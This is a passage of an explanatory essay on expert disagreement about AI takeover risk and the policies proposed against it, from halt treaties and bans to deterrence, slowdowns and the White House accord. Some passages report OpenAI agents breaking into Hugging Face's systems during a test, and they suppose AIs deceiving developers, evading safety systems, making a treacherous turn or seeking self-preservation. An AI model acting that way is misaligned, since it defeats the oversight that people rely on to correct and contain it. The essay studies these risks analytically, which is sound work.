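- society adapts, for example as people come to expect highly personalised software.

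Each stage has its own delays. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor cites the lasting demand for radiologists as evidence that AI often helps workers instead of replacing them. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Narayanan add that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Ordinary users can also be slow to adopt new tools. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, came out, hardly anyone was using them.

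The guide also restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They argue that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. In their view, an AI that improved its own design would still face external limits, such as laws and slow institutions. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted.

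They say that a reader can accept their economic argument without the safety argument, and the economic one is stronger. Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. A hospital has to buy an AI radiologist and reorganise its work around it, but an AI can break into a company's computers without the company adopting anything. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a counterexample to the claim that risks arise only at deployment.

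Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a security failure with limited damage, and that better isolation would have prevented it. That reply is reasonable for the systems of 2026, but it would be less reassuring if a later system were better at finding ways out than its developers were at closing them. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A computer wins at chess by calculating far more than a person can, but they think forecasting is different because a good team with simple tools can already extract almost all the useful information from the data.

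The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology. People can use AI too, so the fair comparison is between a machine and trained people with good tools.

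In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This weakens the case that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion. It doesn't refute the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

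In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also said that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the figure and keep their thesis, because they do not think self-improvement would remove the outside limits. But if advances in capability cannot count against the thesis, only AI's effects on society can, and it might be late to prepare by the time those were clear. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

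### Would a machine want power?

LeCun accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people but doubts that they would want to rule them. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and some social animals a drive to dominate. Engineers design machines, so a machine could be very intelligent and have neither drive.

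LeCun also thinks people could cope with a dangerous machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. If a hostile AI tried to manipulate someone, he argues, that person's own AI assistant would be at least as smart and would block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects discoveries to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and says that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology.

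The usual reply to his point about drives is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a machine to value power for its own sake. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that the way AI is designed may also create conflict. Developers want AI workers that help the companies using them succeed, and companies often compete in ways that leave one of them worse off. If developers built an AI that ignored people and flew off into space, they would then try to build one they could use.

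LeCun's spam filter analogy works for attacks that do limited damage. Some spam always gets through, but people delete it and improve the filter. An attack that ended civilisation would leave nobody to improve the filter. His argument therefore holds only if filters never miss such an attack or if no single failure could end civilisation.

### Does the idea distract people?

Other critics ask why takeover by a superintelligence gets so much attention. Agar and Vilaça argued in 2025 that extinction threats draw attention because they are dramatic. Public concern has grown quickly. In YouGov polls cited by New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023.

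Drama may explain some of that rise, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also gave people who had never used a capable AI reason to reconsider. Nuclear war is dramatic too, and few people would call it an imaginary danger. The objection is a good reason to check whether less dramatic threats are getting too little money and thought, but it is very weak evidence about how probable a dramatic threat is.

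James O'Sullivan's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) is about whose interests the idea of superintelligence serves. One worry is that a company that warns of a godlike machine also advertises its own importance and can present itself as the safest builder. New Humanist describes a pattern in which leaders of AI companies trust their own superintelligence and fear everybody else's. In 2016 Elon Musk warned that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and he now says people can trust his own company, xAI, to develop superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American companies have used talk of a race with China to attract resources and justify lighter regulation.

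It is hard to judge a claim by who gains from it when both sides have something to gain. Peter Thiel, who has invested in several AI companies, warned early on that fear could lead to harmful overregulation. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. On the other side, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the product that companies would profit from. Interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they cannot show whether a superintelligence would escape control.

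The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts the idea of existential risk from AI but doesn't assume that it must come from a superintelligence. *Two types of AI existential risk* distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have withstood. A respondent to Field's survey made a similar point, listing fake news, autonomous weapons and inequality caused by automation as harms that add up.

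Kasirzadeh's account differs from gradual disempowerment because people could still be running everything when the collapse came. Its hardest claim to defend is that society would not recover. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, sometimes several at once, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain why this time would be different. Recovery might fail if AI damaged what societies need to recover, such as trustworthy information and working governments. Accepting this account is no reason to worry less about takeover, since a world weakened by many small harms would be less able to resist a hostile machine.

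### Three sets of predictions

Amadori and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three "doctrines", according to what the experts expect AI to do.

| Doctrine | How fast AI advances | Whether people keep control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence may arrive within years | Its builders do | The first to build it gains overwhelming power over everyone else |
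| Extinction | Superintelligence may arrive within years | Nobody does | Humanity dies out or permanently loses its power |
| Replacement | Usually more slowly | People do | AI takes over many human tasks but leaves the basic economic and political order in place |

Supporters of the dominance doctrine and supporters of the extinction doctrine both expect AI to speed up AI research, and both think that nobody could stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. Someone who lost confidence in alignment research could therefore move from wanting to win the race to wanting to stop it, without changing any other belief.

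The replacement doctrine covers a much wider range of opinion. People who hold it include LeCun, who expects AI to create new jobs, and others who expect almost nobody to have a job. Some experts fit more than one row. In one essay, Amodei describes AI curing most diseases without overturning the world order. But he has also argued that the leader in AI could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, and he thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

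Amadori and colleagues, who work at ControlAI and Conjecture, call for international coordination against these dangers. Their categories help compare predictions but don't capture what people value. Two people might both expect the dominance doctrine to come true, and one might welcome it because her country is ahead.

### What do the two sides disagree about?

Koçak and colleagues tried to find the exact points where opposing arguments diverge. They used transcripts of 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Three language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two of the models worked independently, and the third combined their results. The researchers then classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment.

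The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The table compares how often each kind of premise appears with how often it is the subject of a root disagreement. The examples come from their comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the rest.

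| Kind of premise | What divides LeCun and Yampolskiy | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Could many good AIs make a failure recoverable? | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety to keep up? | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | Does the history of countermeasures apply to dangers with no second chance? | 38.6% | 19.0% |
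| Value | Nothing: both consider extinction unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Nothing at the root | About 5% | About 4% |

Speakers often talk about current facts but seldom disagree about them. Two-thirds of the root disagreements concern what will happen or what causes what. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Debates about AI companions had more disputes over values and definitions, because people disagreed about whether friendship with a machine is real friendship, but that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

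The guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts, and many of them came to talk about science and technology. Language models also inferred the premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning, but they could only judge whether an unstated premise was plausible, not whether the speaker had it in mind. The topic also limits how much values show up, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible and the debate is about how likely it is. Values would show up more in a debate about how much risk to accept.

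### Does familiarity explain the disagreement?

Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. He had emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, tends to want AGI sooner and believes that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

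The table gives average agreement with five statements, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
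| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ least on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, a claim LeCun disputes. They differ much more on whether people could switch such an AI off. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, because a danger can be real but smaller than people generally claim.

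Field thinks some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than people) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

There are good reasons to doubt that ignorance explains much of the disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation might also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment gives this some support. Each participant read one of four texts, and opinions hardly changed whichever text they read. The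 texts included a warning by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

A short text is a weak test of the effect years of study might have, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey. The sample contained at most about ten safety researchers, so a few more replies could easily change their averages. People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer.

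For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group were experts on the subject, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussions.

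The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider range of disasters, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come and how extreme it would be, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

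The institute's newer surveys suggest that superforecasters expect AGI at about the same time as experts do. In June 2026, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The survey used different people and a demanding definition of AGI, so it cannot show that the earlier sceptics changed their minds. But it suggests that people can expect AGI at about the same time and still disagree about whether it will destroy humanity.

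### Four ways humanity might survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity would survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They describe four ways a premise could be false, each with its own difficulties.

In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Perhaps intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, or perhaps today's methods cannot produce systems that plan well. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI may threaten humanity without superintelligence, because millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled many weapons. Recent progress also counts against an early plateau. METR estimates the length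 of the tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model that METR evaluated in 2026. However, long tasks with clear instructions are still easier than running a company or a war.

In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident could lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster helped end travel by airship. But small accidents may not persuade anyone, and one large enough to convince everyone is less likely and would do terrible harm. The failures of 2026 led OpenAI to pause some training, which falls far short of a worldwide ban lasting centuries.

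*Alignment* here requires only that powerful AIs have no reason to destroy humanity. They need not be good, and could, for example, spend their time on obscure mathematics. The difficulty is again that instrumental convergence could bring even these AIs into conflict with people.

With *oversight*, some powerful AIs have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, over which tiny risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in 2,000 years would be about 86%. People could use AI to improve oversight, but each new capability might still bring a dangerous period before safety methods caught up.

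Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate p(doom), Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed. They imagine someone who puts most hope in alignment, and who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chances of failure are then 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, so

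p(doom) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%.

Because the numbers multiply, halving the chance that any one protection fails halves p(doom). If better oversight worked 70% of the time instead of 40%, p(doom) would fall to about 11%. Small differences also compound. Someone who gives each protection a 90% chance of working gets a p(doom) of 0.01%, and someone who gives each 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. Two people can therefore give answers that sound reasonable on each question and still disagree almost as much as LeCun and Yudkowsky.

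Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity. To keep p(doom) below 5%, alignment and oversight would together have to work in more than 75% of the remaining cases. They think few people could justify that much confidence.

Their method makes sceptics explain what they are relying on. LeCun relies mostly on alignment, since he thinks machines will lack the drive to dominate, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on oversight. But the result depends partly on how one divides the question. Someone could instead list six things that must all happen for AI to destroy humanity, give each a 70% chance, and get a total risk of about 12%. A person who is unsure about everything will tend to get a low figure by listing either many steps to disaster or many protections against it. The protections may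 also fail together. If alignment fails because an AI has deceived its developers, oversight is more likely to fail as well, and people who estimate each probability separately may overlook this.

The four stories also imply different actions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful AI evades the safety system and destroys humanity. Someone who relies on oversight would call the 2030 rescue a success, while someone who relies on a ban might regret that nobody used the near-disaster to secure one. This is a good reason to publicise near misses. It doesn't justify letting a city be destroyed, because its people would certainly die and the ban might never come.

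### Facts and values

Experts disagree about whether a superintelligence is possible, how soon it could arrive, whether it would seek power and whether people could stop it. These are factual questions, in the broad sense that the answers don't depend on anyone's preferences, but they are hard to settle because most of them concern machines that do not exist yet. Some will become easier to settle with time. For example, if AI stops improving for twenty years, or if slow institutions keep limiting its effects, the sceptics' position will look much stronger. Whether a capable AI would make a treacherous turn is harder to test, because an AI that was going to make one would behave well until it did.

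Experts with different values count different futures as catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues count a world in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one in which AIs govern while people run their own private lives. Someone who thinks self-government is essential would count both and get a higher p(doom) from the same forecasts. Someone who would welcome conscious machines as humanity's successors might get a lower one.

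Experts also disagree about the moral status of AI. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some current or future AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, and this opinion had little connection with people's other views about risk. Whether an AI has moral status depends partly on the factual question of whether machines can have experiences, and partly on which kinds of experience matter.

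Values also determine how people respond to a given probability. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might still favour building superintelligence soon, because she accepts Bostrom's reasoning about the people who would otherwise die of old age. Her colleague might oppose building it at all, even though he puts the risk at only 2%, because most of humanity has not agreed to the gamble. Better forecasts would not bring these two closer together and might push them further apart. If both came to believe the risk was 10%, she would be keener to go ahead and he would be more strongly opposed.

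## What policies follow from the fear of losing control?

People who fear losing control of a superintelligence want very different policies, depending on how hard they think control is. Someone who thinks it will take decades or more to achieve may want a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks developers need a few more years may only want them to slow down, and someone who trusts developers' current safeguards may be content with audits. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a treaty that members could enforce by bombing data centres to a non-binding, one-page accord.

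### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, and its technical governance team has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both would be first members of the coalition's Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions.

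The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will be that capable, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which people can measure.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
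| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, if the run modifies a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have prevented DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

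Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a secret run on a small cluster would be impractical.

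This protection would wear off if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a run that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today.

| Years of further research | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
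| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 day |

After six years, anyone with 16 chips could do the work in a day without approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they think that without this ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

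A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will work.

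The halt might last for decades. It could end once alignment researchers had solved problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

Supporting this treaty requires two pessimistic beliefs about control. The first is that nobody will learn to align a superintelligence soon. The second is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, however careful its owners were, because only a threat that great could justify bombing a country that has attacked nobody. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. But strikes on a nuclear power could start a war, so a government would also have to estimate how much the treaty would reduce the danger and how likely it was that enforcing it would require military force.

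### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it, both of which must hold:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

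The first condition assumes that scientists could establish that a superintelligence was controllable before anyone built it. Yampolskiy thinks full control is impossible, so on his view the condition could never honestly be met and the prohibition would be permanent. The second condition would keep the prohibition in place even if the machine were perfectly obedient, so long as the public did not want it. That allows people who mainly fear tyranny or unemployment to sign alongside people who fear extinction. Because the statement is brief, signatories also do not have to agree on who would declare a consensus, how large a training run may be or what to do about a country that refuses.

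In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, with no condition for lifting the ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the treaty's upper limit. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

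The definition of superintelligence may be the hardest part of a ban to write. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could cover human-level AI. The Standard describes the ban as applying to AI that surpasses people in most fields. A developer whose system was about as good as a human professional would need to know which definition applied.

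Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026. The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban. One user replied that he had terminal lung cancer and that medical research using AI might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027. President Trump opposes such rules, and supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

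The case for a national ban also assumes that other countries would stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would commit the United States to seeking bans abroad, but without those bans, it would mostly change which country took the risk. A six-month delay might still be valuable if researchers were close to solving the control problem, but people who believed that would have little reason to want a permanent ban.

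### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a plan that does not depend on a treaty. They expect that if one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage should then discourage every country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

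The case for deterrence assumes less about control than the case for the treaty does. A government has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the result, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it can and everyone may die if it can't. The government therefore doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

A government that threatens to attack a dangerous AI project has to notice the project in time. This is harder than spotting a missile launch, because a breakthrough in AI might come from a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre. The government might start a war over a commercial product if it attacked too early, or be unable to stop the system if it waited too long. The threat is also aimed at deliberate bids for power, so it will not deter a company that thinks it is training a slightly better assistant, even if the assistant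 turns out to be dangerous. The treaty relies on similar attacks as a last resort, but it would set out in advance which activities could trigger an attack and when the attack had to stop, which should reduce the danger of a misunderstanding.

Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called on AI researchers to depart from their "default path". Deterrence might delay such a machine, but it would not solve the problem of how to control it.

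### Slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

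This approach assumes that developers can learn to control more capable systems if they have more time, and that somebody will see when to slow down. Evaluators inside a company would help with the second, since they could see problems before a product went on sale, but they could not make a rival slow down. TechRadar describes a similar idea from OpenAI, to raise the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would set a limit that never rises.

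Slowing down has much smaller downsides than a long halt if the optimists are right about control, but it only postpones the disaster if they are wrong. Amodei therefore disagrees with Scher and colleagues mostly about alignment research. Scher and colleagues think the field has made little progress, and they doubt that developers can rely on early human-level AIs to complete the research, because any AI capable enough to do so may also be too capable to trust.

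### Limiting access instead of intelligence

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks governments should worry less about how intelligent machines are. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can learn. He models a system's effect on the world as

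*IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is its intelligence, *K* its useful knowledge and *C* its "control", each on a scale from 0 to 1. By control he means the actions open to the machine, not people's power over it, so "access" is a clearer word here.

Suppose a system scores 1 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for access. Its effect is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence reduces the effect to 0.35, but halving its access reduces it to 0.2. Access matters most because it appears in every term. Luuk offers the formula as a simple scheme that fits his assumptions, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

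His better argument is that experiments take time. A superintelligence that wanted to invent a new weapon would probably need to run experiments, and its intelligence would not make cells grow faster. He simulated agents that had to discover a series of useful results by testing ideas. A very intelligent agent deliberately chose the best available test 90% of the time, and an ordinary one did so 10% of the time. Otherwise they chose at random. The intelligent agent finished at most 8.9 times as fast. When some steps in a digital setting also needed outside approval, its speed advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

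The intelligent agent's advantage depends largely on the numbers Luuk chose. In this comparison, it can be at most nine times as fast, because 90% is nine times 10%. Against an agent that chose almost entirely at random, it was up to 82 times as fast. The simulation also gives every agent tests of the same length, but a real superintelligence might invent quicker tests or run thousands at once.

The main difficulty is that a machine can use intelligence to gain access. Luuk counts a break-in as an increase in access, which keeps his categories separate, but a more intelligent machine would presumably be better at breaking in. Bostrom raised the same objection to confinement, and the attack on Hugging Face was a modest example of the problem. Luuk accepts that his bottlenecks are weaker where everything happens on computers, and he favours designs that "put physics in the loop", so that a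 machine cannot act at digital speed. His advice is sensible for today's agents and for laboratories that hold dangerous materials, but using it instead of a limit on intelligence would require confidence that people could keep a superintelligence inside the boundaries they set.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

Companies and governments have so far adopted only the mildest measures. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

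The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or require a single method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits. It also does not limit what they may build. The accord therefore suits someone who shares Agar's expectation that developers will find and correct failures as they go. Its audits could also help people who expect worse, because a government that later wanted binding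 limits would need inspectors who knew how to examine these systems. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. In official American usage, "super intelligence" can therefore now include an ordinary chatbot. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

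The new vocabulary extends to diplomacy. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims before travelling to China that month, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Express Tribune reported China's view of the dialogue under the headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

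VOA reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this on television, but no written statement after the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, welcomed the understanding but said the two countries need to define which decisions humans must make. He fears that without such limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then formally approve each decision but have little control over it, like the chief executive in Aguirre's example.

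These talks resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, which starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels and reaches binding limits much later. Neither government has committed to the later stages. In November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good".

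### Could a country cheat?

A halt would be dangerous for countries that kept to it if others could secretly carry on. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is therefore well within the range where cheating would be hard to spot.

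Small clusters might not matter much. At the speed assumed above, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach the treaty's upper limit in about four months, but a run a hundred times as large, closer to the scale of the biggest runs of 2025, would take it 32 years. Serious cheating would require many more chips, and people to work on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if they disappeared into a secret project. Treaty members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

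A weakness of the draft is that its Executive Council must agree unanimously to each inspection of a suspicious site. While the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would still have satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would suggest guilt, but suspicion is a poor basis for an air strike.

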